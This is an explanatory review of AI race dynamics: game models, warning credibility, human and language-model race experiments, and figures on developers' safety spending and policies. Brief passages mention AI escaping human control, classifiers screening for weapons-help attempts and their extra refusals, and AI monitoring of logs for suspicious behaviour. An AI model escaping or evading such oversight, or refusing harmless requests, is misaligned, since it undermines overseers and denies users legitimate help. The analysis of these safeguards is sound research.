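A method like this needs no agreement, since a developer that wants a better product will adopt it anyway. But it may also bring dangerous capabilities sooner. By Gan's figures, a month of delay at full racing speed lowers the total hazard of the takeoff by about 6%. As a rough guide, then, a safety method that shortened the whole takeoff by a month would have to lower the hazard by about 6% to offset the lost time. Many methods could do that, but one that shortened the takeoff by six months would have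 to lower the hazard far more.

One reply is that a developer with more capability has more room to prioritize safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a reasonable developer that is in a hurry and values both safety and usefulness. If each further gain in usefulness matters less to this developer, capability research makes it willing to give up more usefulness for safety, because it would still have a good product. This effect is the opposite of risk compensation, and which of the two is larger depends on how quickly the value of extra capability declines. In a close race, that value may hardly decline at all, because a small lead can win customers.

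Avoiding methods that raise capability creates a different problem. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe) argues that cautious developers will adopt safety research even when it is expensive or reduces performance, while reckless ones may reject it. The research would then help the reckless developers win.

In an invented example, a cautious and a reckless developer are equally likely to win. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 5% if the cautious developer wins and 40% if the reckless one does, so the overall risk is 22.5%. A new method lowers the 5% to 2% but slows the cautious developer down. If that developer's chance of winning falls below 46%, the overall risk is higher than before. The argument therefore applies to methods that improve safety modestly but slow development a lot,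 and not to methods that save time, which help the cautious developer most.

### Knowledge in return for restraint

A developer that is ahead could also share its knowledge with rivals in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, studies such a bargain between two states competing for transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons.

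In each period, either state can fund research, which may produce a discovery or cause an accident that harms both. Each discovery has some chance of being the breakthrough, so neither state knows how many it will take. Discoveries also bring everyday benefits. A state gets all of these benefits if only it has the knowledge, and splits them with its rival if both have it.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops doing research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself and is certain to win. The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Accidents become rarer because only one state is experimenting, and it shares designs it has already tested.

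With no outside authority to enforce the deal, the developers rely on the threat of a race. If the leader withholds a discovery it owes, or the laggard starts doing research, they race from then on. Sharing keeps the laggard close enough to compete, so the threat remains effective. Regular cash payments are less reliable. If the leader only pays the laggard to stay out, the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and resumes racing while it still can. The leader foresees that too, so the deal may collapse before it starts. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. However, Stafford and Trager find some cases in which regular payments work and sharing doesn't.

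Whether the deal works can depend on how far ahead the leader is. In Stafford and Trager's main example, it works if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the laggard prefers to try to overtake it. If the leader is three or more ahead, it would rather keep its discoveries and risk a race that it will probably win. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it occurs when the everyday benefits of AI are moderate. If the benefits are small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even if the leader shares nothing. If they are very large, both states race whatever the gap.

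Less obviously, higher stakes can encourage sharing. In the example, whichever developer loses the race is worse off by 4 per period forever. If that loss falls to 1, the leader has less to fear from a race and won't share safety knowledge, whatever the gap between the two.

The deal can hold despite some secrecy. If the laggard can do research in secret, it may still prefer to comply if the breakthrough is probably far away, or if accidents are likely or would be severe. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to hand over one discovery at fixed intervals. But a leader that has made no discoveries for a long time may have nothing left to give, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating, so the deal can end even if the leader hasn't cheated.

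Stafford and Trager see a real example in the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to the first draft, and the United States and the Soviet Union added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. Some of the countries that objected were close to being able to build a bomb, which gave the superpowers a reason to make concessions. Some historians, however, doubt that the treaty was meant as a trade. Some studies also find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, although one of those studies finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely.

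Companies would find the bargain harder than states would. The laggard would have to give up frontier research, which for an AI company may be most of its business, and the leader would have to hand over technology it sells. The model also has only two players, so it leaves out a third developer that might overtake both while they keep to their agreement.

### Publishing every capability finding

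In that bargain, the leading developer shares old discoveries and stays ahead. Gan concludes that if developers instead published every capability finding immediately, they would slow down to the pace a common rule would set.

Immediate publication would remove both causes of racing in Gan's model. A developer's discoveries would advance its rivals as much as itself, so working faster would no longer improve its chance of winning the prize. Each developer would also weigh the full hazard against the full gain in time, because its research would bring everyone's arrival forward and raise the hazard for everyone in the same proportion.

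In the scenario with a 75% risk at full speed, average research would fall from 50% of compute to 0.06%. This is the same extreme figure as under a common rule, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

The result requires complete and immediate publication. If developers published late, each would have a head start during the delay. By Gan's contest formula, a six-month head start over two equal rivals raises a developer's chance of winning from 33% to 44%. Private research would bring back the incentive to race in the same way, and publication alone gives nobody the power to stop it. The model leaves out foreign developers, who could also read the findings. It also covers only the danger of AI escaping human control, not the harm that criminals or terrorists might do with published methods.

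Publishing safety findings makes AI systems safer but doesn't stop developers from getting ahead with capability research that they keep private. Gan's result therefore doesn't support the common proposal that developers share safety knowledge and keep everything else secret.

### Warnings that rivals doubt

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders fix the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing" (Ding, 2026, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*). A developer can benefit if its rivals slow down, so the rivals have reason to wonder whether it is exaggerating the danger.

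*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, analyses this suspicion. Two developers each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. In one result, which the paper calls a hysteresis trap, both require too high a level of risk before they act because they fear losing their place in the race, so even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. In another, a developer that discloses only its most alarming evidence undermines trust in what it shares.

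The more B suspects A of giving false warnings, the less a warning from A raises B's estimate of the danger. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious danger, and that A would certainly warn if the danger were real. If B thinks there is also a 50% chance that A would warn when there was no danger, a warning raises B's estimate only to 18%. If B puts that chance at 5%, the estimate rises to 69%.

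According to the ICML paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. Shared tests could help, since B could run A's test on its own model. But a rival able to reproduce the evidence probably has a similarly capable model, and developers that are close in capability often have the most to gain from racing.

A warning is also more believable if a dishonest developer would find it hard to imitate. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies this idea to the ways developers show good intentions. A public promise means little by itself because anyone can make one. An independent audit is harder to fake, and a developer that delays its own model after giving a warning is more credible because the delay sets it back. But if a signal sets developers back too far, those that send it may not survive the competition.

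### Warnings that make rivals hurry

A safety warning may lead a rival to speed up even if the rival believes it. In Ding's model, a developer finds proof that its AI system has a dangerous capability. A public warning lets defenders prepare, but the rival also learns that it may be falling behind, because such findings are more common in advanced projects. Knowing that the danger is real makes hurrying less attractive to the rival, but it will still hurry if it thinks the developer is sufficiently likely to be ahead.

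Advanced developers lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they withhold warnings more often. In one of Ding's examples, 18% of advanced developers with proof of a danger publish it, compared with 28% of other developers with such proof. The rival therefore infers less progress from a voluntary warning than from one the law required.

Paying developers to give warnings has mixed results. The table uses Ding's illustrative numbers, in which the chance of an accident is 3.6% if nobody can give a warning, and preparing a warning costs 6 units on average.

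| Outside reward for warning | Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.7 | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel as well | 8% | −0.159 |

When developers get no reward for warning a rival, their warnings reduce the risk of an accident, even though they sometimes make the rival hurry. A developer would suffer from an accident too, so it warns only if the protection outweighs the danger from the rival's extra speed. A modest reward leads to more warnings, but a large one leads developers to warn even when the rival's response does more harm than the warning prevents.

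The confidential channel lets a developer tell defenders without telling its rival. In the example, the channel protects people only two thirds as well as a public warning, but combining it with the reward reduces the accident risk more than six times as much as the reward alone. About a third of the advanced developers that report a danger use the channel. The rest warn publicly, and their rivals hurry far less often. The numbers are small and invented, but they support giving developers a private way to report dangers to the people who can fix them. The channel wouldn't help with a danger that only the rival can prevent, such as a flaw in the rival's training methods.

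Tan argues that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", wouldn't slow a race in which the winner takes everything. Many people expect such an accident to bring developers together, and nobody could dismiss it as marketing. But suppose that, in Tan's earlier example, an accident convinces both developers that a disaster would mean a loss of 800 instead of 400. The advantage of being first stays at 70 if they consider their systems equally safe, and rises from 110 to 150 for a developer that trusts its own safeguards more than its rival's. Tan argues that a warning shot slows the race only if it leads governments or developers to change the payoffs, for example by making companies liable for disasters or requiring the winner to share the prize.

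## Experiments with people and language models playing a race

In the models described so far, developers work out which choice benefits them most and expect their rivals to do the same. People often play games differently, so researchers have also run races with human volunteers, with language models and with players acting as companies and governments.

### A race played in rounds

The main experiment builds on a game from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two players race through a set number of steps and choose safe or unsafe development in each round. Safe development costs 1 unit and advances a player one step, while unsafe development costs nothing and advances the player 1.5 steps. The players also split 4 units each round in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first wins 10,000. But a player that chooses unsafe development may suffer a setback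 that wipes out its earnings. The chance of a setback is proportional to the share of rounds in which the player was unsafe.

Han and colleagues used evolutionary game theory to simulate the game with 100 virtual players, who tended to copy whichever strategy earned more. The players could always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy the opponent's last move.

In a race of 100 rounds, the prize matters far more than the income from each round. Payoffs are averages per round, so finishing sooner is worth more. If a player that is always unsafe has a 60% chance of a setback, the prize alone brings these payoffs:

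- Two safe players average 50 units each.
- Two unsafe players average 30 each. They finish 1.5 times as fast, which would bring them 75, but they lose it 60% of the time.
- An unsafe player averages 60 against a safe one, which gets nothing.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Copying the opponent doesn't help, because a player that starts safe against an unsafe opponent never makes up the half step it loses in the first round.

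In general, two players in a short race are better off if both develop safely when the maximum risk is above 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is the speed of unsafe development. That is 33% when *s* is 1.5. But the virtual players settle on safety only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 78% at the same speed. Han and colleagues call the range between these values the dilemma zone, and they think regulation would help there. The upper part of the zone, from 67%, is a stag hunt. The population still ends up unsafe there, because a player loses more by wrongly trusting an opponent than by wrongly distrusting one.

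With more teams, the dilemma zone grows until no level of risk makes the population safe. A larger group is more likely to include a player that is always unsafe, and that player wins.

The prize matters little in a race of a million rounds, because it adds only a hundredth of a unit per round. Without inspections, two safe players each earn 1 per round and two unsafe players each earn 2 before setbacks, so the safe pair does better only if the risk is above 50%. But by the paper's formulas, starting safe and then copying the other player beats always playing unsafe once the risk is above 25%. Between 25% and 50%, the virtual players are more careful than is good for them, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking.

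That advice has a weak basis. It rests only on the players' own payoffs and leaves out harm to the public. In the formulas, the copying player also never suffers a setback, even when it copies an unsafe opponent for nearly the whole race. If it faced the same risk as its opponent, the 25% threshold would rise to 50% and the excess caution would disappear.

### The experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned the game into an online experiment with real money. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338. Each person received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn a bonus of up to £5.

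The software matched people in anonymous pairs and told them that they represented competing companies. Each player could see both players' past moves, progress and accumulated risk. A race had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Unsafe play again advanced a player by 1.5 steps instead of 1. It also earned 1.4 more points in the round, whatever the opponent did. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

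Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe. If the maximum was 60% and a player was unsafe in three of nine rounds, the chance of losing everything was 0.6 × 3/9 = 20%.

Against an opponent who was always safe, that player would finish with 10.5 steps to the opponent's 9 and expect about 91 points after allowing for the setback. If both had always been safe, they would have tied and received 59 points each. But the player could have won with just one unsafe round, which carries a risk of only 6.7% and gives an expected score of 103 points. A player who is always safe is therefore easy to exploit, even when the maximum risk is high.

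Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They later added a third group with a maximum of 10%. They also built a new evolutionary model with a fourth strategy, which starts by playing unsafely and then copies the opponent. The last column of the table gives that model's predictions at its main setting, as reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026).

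| Maximum risk | People analysed | Unsafe choices from round 2 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 99% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 98% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 2% |

The registered comparison found no clear difference. The sample was too small to detect a difference of a point or two, but the data easily rule out anything like the predicted collapse in unsafe play. The model comes closer to the data only when its virtual players respond weakly to payoffs and often switch strategies at random. Each person had also chosen a gamble beforehand to measure their taste for risk, but Domingos and Han could not use that choice to predict who would play unsafely.

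People played unsafely more often when the maximum risk was 10% than when it was 60%. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after adjusting for the similarity of two people in the same pair and for differences in background. Adjusting for background matters because Domingos and Han recruited the groups at different times. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% risk group and 23% of the 60% risk group.

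Even if the difference is real, it suggests very little risk compensation. At the average rates of unsafe play, a winner would face a 34% chance of a setback when the maximum chance was 60%, and a 6% chance when it was 10%. The extra unsafe play cancelled about 3% of the reduction. However, the stakes were small and each player's risk was private.

### Copying the opponent and falling behind

After the registered tests found nothing, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to copy their opponents. The odds of unsafe play were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just been unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. People who began the race with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to play unsafely later, but the evidence is weaker.

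Players' tendency to follow their opponents fits the models in which one developer's caution depends on another's. But Domingos and Han acknowledge that this doesn't show that one unsafe move causes the next, because every move depends on the whole history of the race. An experiment could test whether it does by secretly replacing one player with a computer that chooses its moves at random.

The evidence that falling behind makes people play unsafely is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safely, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of unsafe play by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. Among people who had just played unsafely, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to do so again. The effect is still plausible, because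 earlier experiments with other kinds of contest found that people often take more risks when their chance of winning is low.

The rules of this race also reward unsafe play by anyone who is losing. Losers never suffer setbacks, so a player too far behind to catch up can collect the extra 1.4 points each round without risk. Losing can even yield more points than tying or winning. If the maximum risk is 90% and the opponent is unsafe in all nine rounds, a player who does the same will tie and expect 6.8 points. A player who is safe in the first round and unsafe afterwards will lose by half a step but keep 16.6 points for certain, while the winner expects only 11.8.

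A developer in second place has no such protection, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a shared hazard. The volunteers also couldn't negotiate or make promises. The experiment does show that people may react strongly to a rival's behaviour while hardly reacting to a large change in the danger.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues reported a version of the experiment with language models as the players. They compared seven models with the human volunteers over the first five rounds. The "predictive weight" in the table comes from a statistical analysis that used five facts about the race to predict each player's next move. It is the share of the prediction that came from the opponent's last move.

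| Players | Unsafe choices, rounds 1–5 | Predictive weight of the opponent's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% | 7–34% |

GPT-5.4-nano had the most human average, with almost exactly the same rate of unsafe moves as people, but it didn't play like them, because its opponent's last move did little to predict its next one. The same measure overstates how much Claude Opus 5 responded to its opponent. That model played against itself, and both sides were unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was low and in almost none when it was high. The opponent's last move was therefore mostly a sign of which level of risk applied.

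People also varied more than the models. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' records into eleven common patterns of play and found people in all eleven. Every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two patterns, and 95% of those from GPT-5-nano fell into three. Replacing a varied group of people with many copies of one model would hide much of the variation, even if the model's average were right.

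A language model can also produce sensible-looking moves without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues checked for this with 685 test questions, but only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that wasn't among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of the questions about the rules and all of those about the payoff from a single round. It got 37% right when it had to work out the current state of the race, and 17% when it had to work out expected payoffs. The seven models may have kept track of the race much better, but they weren't given these questions.

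Models sometimes played differently even when the rules stayed the same. In one test, Pham and colleagues replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and set the race in different stories. The choice of story changed the rate of unsafe play by as much as 34 percentage points when P meant safe, but had no effect when Q meant safe. The model had failed a comprehension test for this version, so the result is better evidence of confusion than of changing preferences.

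Instructions about character had an even larger effect. The researchers described each company's executive at six levels of willingness to take risks, and unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points from the lowest level to the highest, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to unsafe play. Anyone using such a simulation to forecast how companies will behave could get almost any answer by changing how they describe the executives.

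The study also doesn't show whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Pham and colleagues ran these larger races with only two small models, and only ten times for each combination of model, risk and group size. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret.

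### Role-play with companies and governments

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which people play the leaders of governments and AI companies as the technology becomes more powerful. Players can do much more than choose between safe and unsafe. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. They concluded that races were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial to reducing the risk of catastrophe, and that the interests of companies and countries were hard to align.

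Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game's developers also found companies generally ended up racing. The companies' players stressed safety when they dealt with governments but often gave it low priority internally. The online experiment couldn't have revealed this kind of behaviour, because each of its players saw everything the other did.

These lessons are the facilitators' judgements about games whose rules their own team wrote. The exercise had no comparison group, such as games in which companies could sign an enforceable agreement. The players also knew they had come to explore the future of AI, and may have acted out the race they expected. The exercise is useful for finding strategies missing from a mathematical model, but it can't show how often real executives would use them.

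### Communication, commitment and shared safety gains

No experiment appears to have let people in an AI race talk to each other, bind themselves to a slower pace or share improvements in safety. Domingos and Han list commitment, monitoring and coordinated slowdown among topics for future work. This is a large gap, because the case for cooperation depends heavily on all three.

The closest evidence on communication comes from a simpler game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) ran a laboratory experiment with 234 people, most of whom played against a chatbot based on GPT-5.2. Some couldn't communicate with it, some could chat before the first round of each game, and some could chat before every round. Communication affected how much people cooperated with the chatbot more than anything else did, and a single exchange was enough to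 produce the effect.

This is encouraging, but each round of this kind of prisoner's dilemma starts afresh. In a race, a player who breaks a promise keeps the lead it gains, and the other may never catch up, so non-binding promises could work less well.

An experiment could test commitment by letting one player publicly give up unsafe moves for several rounds. The volunteers tended to follow their opponents, which suggests that the other player might then slow down too, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict for companies. But some players might instead take the chance to win with a single unsafe round.

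To test shared safety gains, researchers could let a player pay to lower the maximum risk for both sides. They would also need to change the rules so that one player's setback harmed the other. Otherwise, a player would have no selfish reason to make a rival safer.

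## How much time and compute developers give to safety

Company accounts, safety policies and outside reviews give some idea of how much real developers devote to safety. Many of the recent figures are about Anthropic, which published measurements of its own work in September 2026 and opened its accounts to investors a month later.

### Testing before release

As Gan notes, Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that it had delayed releases and limited the early availability of some models so that safety measures could keep pace with capabilities. Outsiders can't easily work out how many weeks such delays lasted, because they would have to know when the model would have come out without the extra safety work. System cards, which developers publish with new models, mostly cover the tests and their results and seldom give the total time spent on testing.

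The clearest recent figure is a limit on government testing in an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. Under the order's voluntary scheme, a developer can give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to PPC Land (2026). A draft from May had allowed 90 days, but Trump put off signing it after the industry objected. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) notes that the signed order also rules out compulsory licences or approval before release.

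These 30 days don't measure how long anyone tests a model. The government can work while the developer runs its own tests, so the scheme may cause no delay. Any delay will affect only the developers that take part. A consultant quoted by PPC Land expects careful companies to join and less careful ones to decline without consequences. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the American frontier developers will probably all take part, if only to prevent stricter rules. The scheme may still miss some dangerous models, because models qualify based only on tests of their cyber capabilities.

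A thorough outside review can take longer than 30 days. METR recently studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using staff interviews and internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The comparison is loose because METR was assessing a whole company rather than testing one model before release.

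The best-known evidence that testing has become shorter dates from April 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The newspaper linked the change to competition, while OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both explanations could be true, and the number of days doesn't show how much each contributed.

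More frequent testing isn't always better. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had found that the shorter interval made teams focus on repeating tests instead of improving them. This reason is plausible, but the change also saved Anthropic time, and nobody outside the company could check which mattered more.

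### Compute for customers, research and safety

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.286 billion. Gan calculates from the same filing that at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving paying customers. At least 73%, or about $6.5 billion, therefore went to research, model development, internal use and free users.

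Gan also collects several estimates by the research group Epoch AI:

| Developer and period | Share of compute spending | What the share covers | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 73% | Everything except paying customers | Company accounts |
| Anthropic, 2025 | At least 62% | Everything except paying customers | Company accounts |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | Research and development | Epoch AI |
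| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | Research and development | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2024 | About three quarters | Research and development | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* divides five developers' compute into research, training and inference (running finished models). It doesn't separate safety work from capability work within those categories.

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-led research and development used about 12%. The two categories may overlap, because AI agents also do safety research.

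The 6% figure comes from a single week, and Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels. One large training run could have made that week unusual. Anthropic manages its compute as one pool and told investors it plans this pool "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so it doesn't keep the accounts an auditor would need.

If the week was typical, and all compute not used to serve paying customers counted as research and development, Anthropic spent roughly $390 million on compute for safety in the first half of 2026, or about 2.4% of its revenue. Gan's takeoff scenario assumes that 5% of all compute goes to safety and 50% to capability research, which gives safety 9% of the two combined. Anthropic's 6% is below that, and far below the third of AI research budgets that Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for in 2024. But their proposal covered all kinds of spending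 and included work on ethical use, so Anthropic's figure might be closer to a third if it also published its spending on staff.

The amount of compute used for safety can also grow quickly while its share stays small. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, a constant 6% share would give safety four times as much compute every year, though compute for capability research would grow just as fast. In Gan's main model, the pace of safety learning depends on safety's share of compute, so this growth alone wouldn't speed it up. It would if the pace depended on the amount of compute instead.

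Some useful safety research needs very little compute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which the company's AI agents worked on the open problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Even so, if agents can do more of this work, compute will become a better measure of safety effort than it was when researchers' time was the main limit.

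A developer can also change the figure by relabeling its work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to write a definition that would still work if companies reframed their projects to get around it. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research pass as something else, and they accept that no definition can exactly identify the work that makes models more powerful. Anthropic has only its reputation to gain by inflating its 6% figure as long as no requirement depends on it, but a legal minimum would give every developer a stronger reason to relabel its work.

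### OpenAI's pledge and outside ratings

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people, and it set up a "superalignment" team to do the work. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been struggling for compute, and *Fortune* reported soon afterwards, from unnamed sources, that it had never received anything close to the promised amount.

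The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because it applied to OpenAI's 2023 compute. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. If its stock of compute grew at the same rate, a fifth of the 2023 stock would be less than 1% of the total three years later. Promising a fixed share of future compute would have cost much more, and outsiders could have checked that promise only if OpenAI had published how it used its compute.

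Without such accounts, people have looked for other signs of safety effort. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to classify the research that developers publish on their websites. One reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate site, which the count apparently missed. Even a complete count would be a weak measure of effort, since a developer may publish its safety research and keep most of its capability research secret.

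Finke recommends the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies on areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, the highest grade was a C+, which Anthropic and OpenAI both received. The panel relies on what companies disclose, so a grade partly measures openness and can't be used to tell how much effort a company puts into safety.

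### What safeguards cost in use

Some safeguards keep using compute after a model's release. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate AI models that check conversations for attempts to get help with dangerous weapons. In early 2025, the company's researchers found that the classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the main model. They also made it refuse an extra 0.38% of requests in ordinary use.

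A year later, Anthropic reported a version that added only about 1% to the compute and refused about one harmless request in 2,000. Most of the reduction in compute came from checking conversations in two stages. The first stage screens every conversation with a test that reuses the main model's calculations and adds very little compute. The second uses a classifier that needs more compute, but only on conversations that look suspicious. Anthropic also reported that the new version was harder to defeat.

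A developer that left out the first version of the classifiers could serve nearly a quarter more customers with the same chips, but it would gain almost nothing by leaving out the second. In the example of developers A and B, this kind of progress reduces the advantage of racing alone. The current policy requires classifiers "at least as robust as" the original ones, so Anthropic can reduce the compute they use only if it maintains the level of protection.

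Some safeguards will probably take more time and compute than a filter for a few kinds of weapons, which deals with a small and recognisable part of what customers ask. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI check the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour. That covers far more activity, and a false alarm may interrupt the company's own researchers. Scientists who work on dangerous diseases may also meet far more refusals from the weapons filter than the average customer does.

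### Promises that depend on rivals

In its early safety policies, Anthropic promised to stop if it couldn't make a model safe enough, regardless of what anyone else did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) still committed it not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic was the first company with a framework of this kind, and 11 others have adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

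Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Firstpost reports that it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

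Anthropic argues that a careful developer that stops alone may make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It changed its policy in anticipation of this situation, which it says has not yet arisen.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with three commitments that depend on its competitors:

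- If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it will at least match their overall protection and delay its own models until it does.
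- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but "will not necessarily delay" its models to do so.

The policy commits Anthropic to use a lead to work on safety, as Carlsmith suggests, and to be careful when everyone else is careful, as a player in a stag hunt would be. It does not commit Anthropic to delay when the race is close and one serious competitor is careless. In the models described earlier, developers are often most tempted to cut safety when the race is close. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

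Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether the commitments to delay apply. They cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. The acceleration counts only if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation is a plausible cause. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier doesn't show that this threshold was met, because it covers only well-specified tasks and the comparison is with a year in which AI was already helping.

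In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that its own release wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google's framework, as described earlier, lets the company consider models already on the market.

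The argument that one more release adds little risk is weaker for a model that might act against its developer's wishes, because a second uncontrolled system is a new danger even if a rival has already released one. The clauses also give a careless developer less to lose, since it can expect less criticism if it knows that others will lower their standards after it does. However, a developer that wants careful rivals now has a reason to make its own safeguards easy to verify, because Anthropic has promised to match them.

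### Why the effect of competition is hard to measure

Safety testing may have become shorter and safety promises weaker as competition grew, but competition is not the only possible cause. Over the same years, developers automated more of their tests, found cheaper safeguards, earned more from customers and faced new laws. Their models also became more capable, which raises both the danger and the reward for being first. Nobody can observe what OpenAI or Anthropic would have done without rivals.

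Companies' explanations are useful but not neutral, because a developer that wants to spend less on safety looks better if it can blame its competitors. Anthropic gave competition as one reason for its new policy, but it also wrote that it could not yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model was too dangerous or which safeguards would then be enough. A developer would have that second problem even without rivals.

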